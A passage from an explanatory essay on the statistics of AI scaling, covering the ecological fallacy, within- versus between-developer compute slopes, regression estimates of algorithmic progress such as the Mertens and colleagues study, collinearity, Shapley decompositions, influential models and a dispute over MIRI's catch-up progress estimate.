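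The weight depends on which models are in the dataset. If each developer's models had been half a step apart instead of a full step, with the same averages and the same within slope, w would be 80% and the pooled slope would be 13. If they had been two steps apart, w would be 20% and the pooled slope would be 7. Two analysts could therefore study the same three companies, make no errors, and still disagree about the effect of compute because one of them included more small models.

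The slopes also change when the analyst groups the nine models differently. If each company released its smallest model in the first year, its middle one in the second and its largest in the third, grouping by year gives average log compute of 24, 25 and 26 and average scores of 50, 55 and 60.

| How the nine models are grouped | Between slope | Within slope | Correlation of group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
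| By developer | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| By release year | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| By amount of compute | 10 | none (compute is constant) | 1 |
| Three arbitrary groups | −5 | 10.9 | −1 |

Grouping by year instead of developer swaps the two slopes, so the between-group slope isn't always larger than the within-group slope. Grouping by compute leaves the pooled slope unchanged but raises the correlation from 0.89 to 1, because averaging hides the differences among models with equal compute. The last row groups A's smallest model with C's two smaller ones, A's two larger models with C's largest, and B's three models together. No one would choose these groups on purpose, but grouping models by country or cloud provider could mix developers in a similar way. All four groupings give perfectly straight lines, so a good fit isn't evidence that the analyst chose the right units.

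### What if this developer had ten times the compute?

Developer A's middle model used 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 40. With ten times the compute, the within slope predicts a score of 45, the pooled slope 50 and the between slope 55.

If A trains a larger model in the same way, the answer is 45, the score of its own larger model. The resulting gain is the direct effect of training compute. B's model of that size scored 55 and C's scored 65, so each company has a 10-point advantage over the one before it even with equal compute. The between slope of 15 is the sum of this advantage and the 5 points from compute.

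The effect of compute depends on where the 10 points came from. B might have had a better team from the start and attracted more investment because of it, in which case giving A more chips would do nothing to close the gap. Or B might have used its larger supply of compute to run more experiments and find better training methods. A could then expect to make the same discoveries with the same resources and enough time, and the total effect of ten times more compute would be 15 points. If a fraction p of the gap came from compute in this way, the total effect would be 5 + 10p, but the nine scores can't determine p because they would be the same for any value of it.

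The pooled slope has no clear causal meaning here. It equals 5 + 10w, where w depends on how widely the models in the dataset are spread. It would match the total effect only if w happened to equal p.

### The case for using aggregates

Robinson hoped his paper would stop researchers from computing "meaningless correlations" between areas, and many took this as a reason to avoid group data altogether. *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* recounts that the use of aggregate analysis then collapsed, even though the statistician Leo Goodman soon worked out conditions under which group data do recover the individual relationship. In the example above, the corresponding condition is that the companies' advantages at equal compute are unrelated to their average compute. If so, the within and between slopes would agree, apart from chance.

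Later research showed that individual data can also mislead. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed the 1930 census using both individual traits and state laws. It found that the racial and immigrant make-up of the states could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between them. Laws that segregated schools had strong effects on illiteracy, especially among Black people. Once the analysis allowed for differences between states, the individual-level link between race or birthplace and illiteracy became considerably weaker. The paper calls the neglect of such context the individualistic fallacy.

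Robinson's own data also support this. In the Middle Atlantic division, 3.7% of Black people and 3.5% of everyone else were illiterate. In the five divisions for which he did not print separate figures, which include the whole South, the rates work out to 19% and 3%. The national individual correlation of 0.203 averages over places where the racial gap in illiteracy ranged from almost none to very large.

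An article from Harvard Medical School gives another example, from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace won a higher share of the vote in regions with more Black residents, although Black people were less likely to vote for him. Firebaugh inferred that other voters were more likely to support Wallace when they lived near more Black people. The regional correlation was misleading about how Black people voted, but it reflected a real effect of the region on other voters.

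A developer's research environment may affect its models as a state's laws affected its residents. Training a larger model doesn't by itself produce a better method, but a company with more compute can test more ideas, and all of its later models, including the small ones, can benefit from the results. Comparing models within the company removes this benefit because the models share it. If compute improves research, the between slope may be closer to the total effect than the within slope.

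That is a reason to take the between slope seriously, but the original problem remains. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, still took Robinson's main lesson to be that group data can estimate individual associations only in very rare situations. But *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* questions the belief that individual associations are inherently closer to the causal truth. Both can be right, because the location of the confounding determines which level is more misleading.

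### What each slope assumes

An analyst who reads the within slope as the direct effect of compute has to assume that a developer's larger models differ from its smaller ones only in compute. This is plausible for a family of models released together and trained with one recipe, but much less so for successive generations. If A's three models came out a year apart, its methods probably improved in between, and some of the 5 points would come from those improvements. A developer may also give its largest model the best data and the most attention. To answer the question about ten times more compute, the analyst must also assume that the line stays straight beyond the sizes already trained.

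Reading the between slope as a total effect requires stronger assumptions. The companies' average compute must differ for reasons that don't otherwise affect capability, such as an accident of chip supply. If good teams attract more funding, the slope is too high. The weaker company must also be able to turn compute into research as well as the stronger one did, and have enough time to do so. The slope also leaves out discoveries that spread between companies. If A can read C's papers, then C's compute has raised A's scores too, which narrows the gap. The between slope would then understate what the whole industry gains from more compute, even if it correctly describes the advantage one company gets over another.

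Random errors in compute estimates usually shrink the between-company slope less than the within-company slope, especially if each company's models are close together in size, because the errors partly cancel when the analyst averages several models. An error that affects all of a company's models, such as a wrong guess about how efficiently it runs its chips, remains after averaging, but comparisons within the company remove it.

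The number of groups is another limit. The between slope is estimated from only three company averages, however many models A, B and C release. Hundreds of extra models would make each average more precise, but they would not show whether a fourth company with ample compute would also be good at research.

### Observational scaling laws

Before 2024, researchers usually measured how capability rises with compute within a single model family, often with only three to five models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a way to combine many families without assuming that they all use compute equally well. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 openly available models from 21 families, without training any new models.

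They first reduced the eight scores to a few underlying capabilities using principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of scores that vary most across models. One combination, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. They then described each capability S of a model m in family f as

S_m ≈ θ_f × log(C_m) + ν_f

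where C_m is the model's training compute. The slope θ_f and the intercept ν_f can both differ from family to family. In the families with known compute and a consistent training recipe, the first capability rose almost in a straight line with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a family with three to five models gives a line little chance to fit badly. But the pattern held across many families, including ones trained mainly on computer code or on many languages.

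Ruan and colleagues also converted capabilities into a common unit by estimating how much compute a reference family would need to match a given model. In the invented example, developer A can serve as the reference. B's smallest model used 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 50. A's line gives 45 at 10²⁵ FLOP and rises 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so A would need 10²⁶ FLOP to reach 50. B is therefore 100 times as efficient as A, and because their slopes are equal, the ratio is the same at every size.

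When the slopes differ, no single number describes the gap. Suppose two families both score 45 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but one gains 5 points per tenfold increase in compute and the other gains 8. At 10²⁶ FLOP the steeper family scores 53, and the other would need about 4 times as much compute to match it. At 10²⁷ FLOP it would need about 16 times as much. A claim that one developer is "ten times as efficient" as another may therefore hold only at one scale.

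Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting it on 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicting how 30 larger ones would do on other tasks, including arithmetic and unscrambling words. Predictions from the underlying capabilities were much more accurate than predictions from training compute. They think this is probably because a FLOP in one model family isn't comparable to a FLOP in another, the same problem that affects the pooled slope. They also published their formulas, checked them four months later on 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and report that the predictions held up well.

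These tests support the view that models from different families share a common set of capabilities. They provide much less evidence about what produces those capabilities, because the successful predictions used benchmark scores to predict other scores. The family slopes and intercepts describe how compute relates to capability, but they combine many possible causes. For example, Microsoft's Phi models can look more efficient than they are because they trained on synthetic data that the usual compute estimate doesn't account for.

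Later studies have used similar structures on newer data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses one capability number instead of several, Whitfill and colleagues fitted a shared slope to both of their model families, and Mertens and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each developer instead of each family. Each choice affects which comparisons determine the slope. A shared slope makes better use of scarce data, but it hides the kind of difference between families that Ruan and colleagues allowed for.

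### Matching the unit to the question

To predict what a larger training run would achieve with today's methods, an analyst should compare models within one family, trained at about the same time with the same recipe. This comparison is also the relevant one for estimating the immediate effect of a limit on training runs. Averages by company or year would also reflect differences in methods that the limit does not directly change.

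For an investor deciding whether to give a company ten times its current budget, the company is the more natural unit, since the money would also pay for experiments and staff. The within slope for training compute is probably too low because it leaves out any gains from research. The between slope is too high if successful companies attract more money. The two slopes can serve as rough lower and upper bounds when both biases are present and others are small. In the example, the range would be 5 to 15 points. Following the same companies before and after a change in their budgets would narrow the range, provided that the change wasn't a response to better models. For a question about national policy, countries may be the more natural unit, although few have frontier developers.

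Yearly averages or yearly records are suitable for extrapolating a trend, but they are the hardest to interpret causally. The frontier has recently advanced by 0.7 tenfold steps of compute and 14 index points a year, which gives a slope between years of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. That slope includes the effect of every improvement in data, methods and run-time reasoning over the same period. It may give good forecasts while all of these keep growing together, but it would probably overestimate the gain from a larger training run alone.

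When model-level data exist, the analyst doesn't have to choose between the levels in advance. One regression can include both a model's own compute and its developer's average. For the nine invented models, the result is

score = 5 × (model's log compute) + 10 × (developer's average log compute) − 320

which reproduces every score exactly. The 10 is the extra advantage of belonging to a company with more compute, and the analyst can then look for evidence of what caused it.

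An analyst who has only company averages can't recover the within-company slope without further assumptions. *Unravelling Ecological Analysis* (Steel, Tranmer and Holt) describes a way to reduce the bias by adjusting for other variables that capture how the groups differ. For AI developers, these might include the number of researchers or the quality of the training data. But if a company's compute helped it attract those researchers, adjusting for their number also removes part of compute's total effect. The analyst therefore has to decide which effect to estimate before choosing the adjustments.

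## Splitting progress between compute and algorithms by regression

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to compare how much compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance in different years, which requires no regression. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, using the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

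The estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the level of performance chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how quickly compute requirements halved at several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, the same image-recognition benchmark. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.7 months at 88%. An old method may need practically unlimited compute to match a recent record, so a demanding threshold makes algorithms look responsible for almost all the progress. Regression uses all the models at once and so needs no threshold, but the analyst has to assume a formula for how capability depends on compute.

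### Turning coefficients into compute multipliers

A typical formula is

log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the logit of the benchmark score y, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, y / (1 − y). A score of 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, a score of 90% gives odds of 9 and log-odds of 2.2, and a score of 99% gives log-odds of 4.6. A straight line fitted to log-odds becomes an S-curve when converted back into percentages, so it never predicts a score above 100%, as a straight line fitted to raw scores eventually would.

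The slope β is the gain in log-odds from ten times more compute. The period and developer effects are fixed effects, or separate intercepts for each period and each developer. A period effect of 0.4 means that models from that period have log-odds 0.4 higher than models from the base period with the same compute and developer. Most studies interpret the period effect as industry-wide algorithmic progress. The developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage at equal compute, and the residual is what is specific to one model.

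To express an effect as an amount of compute, the analyst finds the multiplier M that would raise the log-odds by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds β × log₁₀(M), so

β × log₁₀(M) = effect, and therefore M = 10^(effect / β)

With a slope of 0.8, a period effect of 0.4 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The multiplier rises to 10 with a slope of 0.4 and to 100 with a slope of 0.2. Because the exponent is the effect divided by the slope, a moderate error in the slope can produce a very large error in the multiplier.

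### Dividing a gain between its causes

A multiplier measures how much compute better methods can replace. Working out their share of a rise in scores is harder, because on an S-shaped curve the size of each contribution depends on which one comes first. Say a model scores 50%, more compute adds 2 to its log-odds, and better algorithms add 1. The final score is 95% in either order, but the steps differ:

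| Order | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 38 points | 7 points |
| Algorithms first | 22 points | 23 points |
| Average | 30 points | 15 points |

Algorithms account for 16% or 51% of the gain, depending on the order in which the two inputs are changed. A Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, averages over all possible orders, and here it assigns a third of the gain to algorithms. With three inputs, there are six orders to average.

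Some studies apply the same procedure to R². The analyst adds the inputs to the regression in every possible order, records how much each one raises R², and averages the results for each input. This divides up the differences among all the models in the dataset instead of the gain from one model to a better one. The two versions can give very different shares.

### Early estimates

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses historical data from five fields and the simplest kind of regression, with computing power as the only input. The standard error in brackets is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate is a 95% interval.

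| Field | Data points | Effect of ten times more computing power | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 31 | 242 more rating points (16) | 0.88 |
| Computer Go | 104 | 246 more rating points (24) | 0.49 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33 °F less error (0.02) | 0.94 |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 (1.5) | 0.87 |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 33 | 43 points higher success rate (3) | 0.85 |

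From these values and those for longer-range forecasts, they concluded that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement. But only the oil regression removes the time trend first. In the other fields, software improved while computers got faster, so the slope for computing power includes some of the benefit of better software.

Chess shows how large this problem can be. Thompson and colleagues attributed only 12% of the variation in chess performance to factors other than computing power, such as better algorithms. Yet they also cite research showing that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed far more computing power to reach that level a few years later. Better software evidently contributed much more than the 12% figure suggests.

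Thompson and colleagues base their claim that computing power causes progress on engineering tests, not on the regressions. One such test is to let a weather model run for longer and see whether its forecasts improve. These tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't establish what share of past progress it produced.

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset of 124 image classifiers and included the date in their regression. In their formula, a shortage of either compute or training images limits accuracy, and both effective compute and effective data can grow from year to year as methods improve. They estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.95 months (95% interval 3.55 to 25.4 months), which multiplies it by about 2.5 a year (interval 1.4 to 10).

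They then used a Shapley decomposition to compare pairs of well-known models. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the predicted gain from AlexNet to the later classifier ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which used far more compute and data. The shares barely changed when they measured gains in log-odds instead of accuracy. The share of progress that comes from algorithms can therefore have several correct values even within one fitted model, because the inputs grew at different rates in the periods covered by different pairs.

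Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next in a text. In simplified notation, their formula is

loss = A × e^(−a × t) / N^p + B × e^(−b × t) / D^q

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is time in years. A year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying parameters by e^(a/p) and data by e^(b/q). Because compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, the yearly compute multiplier is the product of the two. With their central estimates, the factors are about 1.06 for parameters and 2.5 for data, which gives 2.6.

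Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own. When one estimate is too high, the other tends to be too low, so the data determine the combined multiplier more precisely than either factor. In their main estimate, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a multiplier of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). They tested about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten that predicted best widened the interval for the halving time to 1.5–17.6 months.

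Their Shapley decomposition assigned 60% to 95% of the gains to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. They warned that developers had introduced new algorithms and scaled up at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. They also noted that their trend implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2014 and 2023, although their data show no gain even half that large.

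### Why the date and compute are hard to separate

When two inputs move together so closely that a regression can't tell them apart, they are collinear. At the frontier, compute and the date are nearly so. Suppose, as before, that each year the frontier rises 14 index points and training compute rises 0.7 tenfold steps. If every model were exactly on these trends, its release date would reveal its compute. Any slope β between 0 and 20 points per tenfold increase would fit perfectly, as long as the yearly effect of algorithms was 14 − 0.7β. The yearly multiplier would then be

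M = 10^((14 − 0.7β) / β)

and all the rows in this table would fit the data equally well:

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points a year from algorithms | Compute's share of progress | Compute multiplier a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 75% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7 | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 25% | 126 |

A lower slope affects the multiplier twice, because it leaves more of the progress to algorithms and makes each point worth more compute.

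Real models deviate from the trends, so a regression gives a single best estimate, but often an imprecise one. If log compute and date have correlation ρ, the standard error of the slope is 1 / √(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, this factor is 3.2, so the analyst needs about ten times as many models to get the same precision.

The regression relies on models with unusual compute for their date to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, and small models released late are especially useful. Comparing them with large models from the same period gives the slope on compute, and comparing them with older models of the same size gives the effect of time. But few of these models are at the frontier, so the analyst must assume that compute has the same effect at the frontier, and also that small and large models from one period differ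 only in compute. Small models trained on a larger model's outputs break the second assumption and make the slope too low.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) takes the slope from somewhere else. Its formula is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data. It first estimates k within the Llama families and gets an average of 0.168. With that slope fixed, it calculates b for each model and finds that b rose 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. The multiplier is e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 a year.

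The range is 1 to 50, mostly because the slope is so uncertain. The first Llama family implies a multiplier of 5, Llama 2 implies 4, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. The paper does not explain the low slope of Llama 3.1 and treats it as more suspect, but keeps it in the average.

Its appendix also estimates the multiplier in two other ways. The last column below is calculated from the published figures, assuming that frontier compute grows fivefold a year.

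| Source of the slope | Compute multiplier a year | Range or 95% interval | Compute's share of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models within each Llama family | 6 | 1–50 | 48% |
| All models, ignoring the date | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 | 63% |
| All models, with the date in the regression | 20 | 7–40 | 35% |

The second row probably understates algorithmic progress. Larger models tend to be newer, so a compute slope estimated without the date includes some of the gains from better methods. The third row corrects for this but is vulnerable to collinearity, and errors in the compute estimates can cause some of the effect of compute to be attributed to the date. The first row avoids both problems but uses only the twelve Llama models. A direct search in the appendix for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gives yearly multipliers between 2 and 400.

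### Scale and "secret sauce" in 809 models

The most detailed study of this kind is the February 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues. They asked whether leading developers have a "secret sauce", meaning proprietary methods that get more capability from the same compute, or have simply used more compute. They fitted the formula with period and developer effects to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure of capability is MMLU-Pro scores, corrected for random guessing. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use at run time.

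Most of the data come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. Many entries are modified versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues found the number of training tokens for 211 base models, which underlie 770 of the leaderboard's entries, and gave each modified version the token count of its base model. The dataset therefore contains far fewer independent training runs than models.

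They divided the models into three periods, gave ten major developers their own effects, and put all other developers into three groups by the average compute of their models. In the full sample, the slope was 0.789, so ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or 2.2. The effect of the last period, relative to the first, was 0.692, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or 7.5.

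Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on only the major developers' models, and then on the smaller and larger halves of those models separately. The multipliers and intervals in the table are calculated from their published coefficients.

| Sample | Models | Slope (standard error) | Last-period effect (standard error) | Multiplier | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 | 2.2–25 |
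| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 | 0.7–7.4 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 | 0.2–12 |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 | 2–1,300 |

These intervals assume that the errors in the two coefficients are independent. But compute and date rise together, so an overestimate of the slope probably tends to come with an underestimate of the period effect, and the true intervals are likely to be wider.

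The multiplier for larger models is 30 times the one for smaller models, but all four intervals overlap between 2.2 and 7.4, so the difference could be chance. It could also be real. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports controlled experiments in which total gains were only about eightfold at the performance of a very small transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and much larger at greater scale.

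Attenuation is another possible explanation, because the larger half includes the proprietary models with the roughest compute estimates and covers a narrower range of compute. If the true slope for large models is higher than 0.467, the multiplier of 51 is too high. The multiplier of 7.5 is more precise, but it mostly describes models well behind the frontier.

The multiplier of 7.5 also doesn't imply a steady trend. In the full sample, the effect is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, so taken literally, all of the shared progress happened between the first two periods. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, which gives an average multiplier of 3.5 a year, but the regression provides little evidence that progress continued at that rate.

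The developer effects are just as uneven. Relative to small developers, Microsoft's effect is equivalent to about 60 times more compute, and DeepSeek's to 2.3 times more. OpenAI's effect of 0.805 is equivalent to about 10 times more, but its standard error is 0.692, so the data are also compatible with no advantage. The evidence that some developers are more efficient than others is much stronger than the evidence about OpenAI in particular.

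### How much of the frontier gain came from scale?

Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while estimated training compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. The full-sample slope is 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, so an increase of 3.7 orders of magnitude would add 2.9, more than the whole gain.

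The other samples give different results. The first row below matches the published breakdown, and the other two are calculated from the coefficients for major developers.

| Coefficients from | Compute | Shared progress | Developer | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.3 | 2.5 |
| 122 models from major developers | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 2.5 |
| 61 larger models from major developers | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 2.5 |

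The remainder is negative because GPT-4.5 scored worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date, while Llama 2 70B scored better than the regression predicts for a comparable Meta model. Choosing GPT-4.5 as the endpoint therefore affects the result.

With the slope for larger models, compute explains 1.7 of the 2.5, or 68%. This slope seems more relevant to a comparison between two frontier models, but it is also the one that measurement error is most likely to have lowered. Its standard error of 0.116 gives a 95% interval for compute's contribution of 0.9 to 2.6, or about a third of the gain to all of it. With the full-sample slope, the interval is 1.5 to 4.3. Compute is the largest positive contribution in all three rows, but the data don't support a precise estimate of its share.

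The paper's headline claim that scale explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance comes from a separate calculation, which concerns the level of each model's score rather than the gain between models. Mertens and colleagues divided the part of a model's log-odds that comes from compute by the sum of all the parts, which gave 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

A share of a level has to be measured from a starting point. Every model uses some compute, so the analyst has to choose an amount to treat as zero. Starting from about 10¹⁸ FLOP reproduces both published percentages, while starting from 10²¹ FLOP with the same coefficients would give 62% and 84%. The models and the effect of compute are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of starting point.

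### Explained variation and causal shares

Mertens and colleagues also applied a Shapley decomposition to R². Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in log-odds, developer effects for 14%, and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. So in the same regression, with a slope of 0.789, compute accounts for 32% of the differences among models, 88% of GPT-4.5's score, and about 115% of the gain at the frontier.

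The first figure is low partly because many models in the dataset are slight variants of one another, with similar compute and different fine-tuning. An input's share of explained variation depends on how widely it varies in the sample as well as on how strong its effect is. If every developer had used the same amount of compute, compute's share would have been zero, even though using more would have helped just as much. The models in this dataset differ greatly in compute, with the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as the 5th, and a sample with a narrower range would have given compute a smaller share.

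Collinearity causes a different problem. Suppose that, among frontier models, compute alone explains 90% of the variation in capability, the date alone explains 90%, and both together explain 91%. Adding compute first raises R² by 90 percentage points, and adding it second raises R² by 1, so its Shapley share is the average, 45.5%. The date gets the same share. The split would be even whether compute had caused nearly all of the progress or almost none. Averaging over orders divides credit fairly when there is no other information, but it doesn't show how much progress compute caused.

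The coefficients can also still be confounded by advantages that a company gives to only some of its models, because the developer effects remove only the advantages that all its models share.

### How well the results hold up

Mertens and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. Because the estimates for proprietary models are doubtful, they removed those models and repeated the analysis with the remaining 793. The best model of the last period was then DeepSeek V3, with 10^25.8 FLOP and a score of 73.2%. Compute contributed 1.5 to the rise in log-odds since Llama 2 70B. They list the total rise as 2.5, but the two models' scores imply 1.8, so compute's share would be about 80%. This result is reassuring about the estimates for proprietary models, but the exclusion also removed most of the models that made up the closed frontier.

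Replacing the three periods with separate quarters, or with a smooth curve over time, had little effect on the division of explained variation or on the estimated advantages of developers. Two other versions of the S-shaped curve, one flatter near the top and one steeper, gave similar results. Including ten reasoning models reduced the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, but scale remained the largest factor.

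On MATH Level 5, the multiplier for shared progress was 11 instead of 7.5. Compute's share of the best model's score was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. The main pattern is therefore not limited to MMLU-Pro, though compute's share fell slightly on MATH Level 5 and rose on MMLU-Pro.

These checks make it less likely that the results come from one unusual choice of benchmark, curve or time period. But the results still depend on the slope, because most of the checks estimate it from the full range of models and then apply it to the frontier.

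Mertens and colleagues also let the slope differ between periods, to see whether newer methods make additional compute more valuable. The slope was 0.642 in the first period and 0.160 higher in the last, but the difference had a standard error of 0.193 and was not statistically significant. If real, an increase of 0.160 would make the benefit of newer methods 0.8 larger for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP than for one trained with 10²², which is more than the entire shared effect of 0.692 in the main regression. The data are too imprecise to tell whether algorithmic progress helped frontier models about as much as small ones or more than twice as much.

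## Outliers and influential models

One unusual model can change the result of a regression, but it is often not the model farthest from the fitted line. A model is influential if removing it would noticeably move the line. Its influence depends on its residual, which is its vertical distance from the line, and on its leverage, which measures how far its compute is from that of the other models.

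### Leverage and influence

In a regression with one input, the leverage of model i is

h_i = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)² / Σ(x_j − x̄)²

where n is the number of models, x_i is the model's log compute, x̄ is the average log compute, and the sum runs over all the models. Leverage doesn't depend on the model's score at all. The score comes in through the residual e_i, and including model i changes the slope by

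(x_i − x̄) × e_i / [(1 − h_i) × Σ(x_j − x̄)²]

The nine invented models from three developers had a pooled slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. We can add a tenth model to them.

| Added model | Log compute | Score | Leverage | Residual | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and mediocre | 28 | 60 | 0.46 | −13 | 6.6 |
| Cheap and strong | 24.5 | 70 | 0.12 | +18 | 9.3 |

The cheap model is further from its fitted line than the large model is, but it hardly tilts the line because its compute is close to average. The large model pulls the line towards itself, which reduces its own residual. It is 25 points from the original line through the other nine models, while the cheap model is 20 points from it. An analyst who fitted all ten models and then looked for the biggest residuals could therefore miss the model that tilts the line most.

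Differences in the slope become larger when it is converted into a rate of algorithmic progress. If the frontier gains 14 points a year while compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude, a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute implies that algorithmic efficiency improves fivefold a year. A slope of 9.3 implies a 6.5-fold improvement, and a slope of 6.6 implies a 26-fold improvement.

Some large models have unremarkable scores. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had a very large training run but did not clearly outperform the best models from competing labs, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

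### MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress

Some methods depend on individual models much more than an ordinary regression does. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, used one such method to study catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls after some model first reaches it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The usual figure had been about threefold a year, from older data that covered only the main stage of training.

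The method has five steps:

1. Take each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database, and its score from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. Set a threshold at every five points on the index, from 5 to 65.
3. At each threshold, go through the models that reached it in order of release, and keep only those that used less compute than every earlier one.
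4. Fit a line to the log compute of these record-setters against their release dates. Its slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed.
5. Combine the slopes from the different thresholds.

The mean across thresholds, weighted by the author's subjective judgement of how informative each one was, is a fall of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold. The median is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold.

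The table shows the nine thresholds that had any weight in the mean. The last column gives the lowest and highest results from removing one record-setter at a time. (After each removal the author worked out the record-setters again, since another model may take the vacant place.)

| Threshold | Models that reached it | Record-setters | Fall in compute a year | Range with one record-setter removed |
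|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× | 9–22× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× | 1.2–10,000,000× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× | 8–13× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9× | 8–33× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× | 50–320× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× | 14–26× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× | 21–9,500× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16× | 9–17,000× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300–210,000× |

One critic objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, later models can reach it with less compute without being especially efficient. The critic also considered the method plainly unreliable because its results range from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, depending on the threshold and on which compute estimates it includes.

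The author replied that Llama 3.1 405B sets a record only at the threshold of 25, and isn't the most influential model even there. Grok 3 has more influence, but without it the fall at the threshold of 45 is still about 3,300-fold. The thresholds of 30, 35 and 40 include neither model and show falls of 16-fold to 26-fold. When the author removed both models and reran the whole analysis, the weighted mean dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim, but not the broader complaint about reliability.

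I think that complaint holds up better than the specific objection.

The threshold of 45 has 12% of the weight in the mean but accounts for 30% of the total, and leaving it out lowers the mean from 57-fold to 25-fold. Its slope is steep partly because the dates are close together. With only the compute estimates rated "confident", the line at 45 covers two months of 2025. Compute falls about fivefold over those two months, which is equivalent to 19,000-fold a year. Epoch AI treats results like these as obvious outliers and trusts the median more.

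The nine slopes are also less independent than they look, because one cheap model can set records at several thresholds. Three of the lines end on 15 July 2025 and four end on 10 September. The critic noticed that a key data point at the threshold of 25 was EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a tiny model. Neither side explained its high score.

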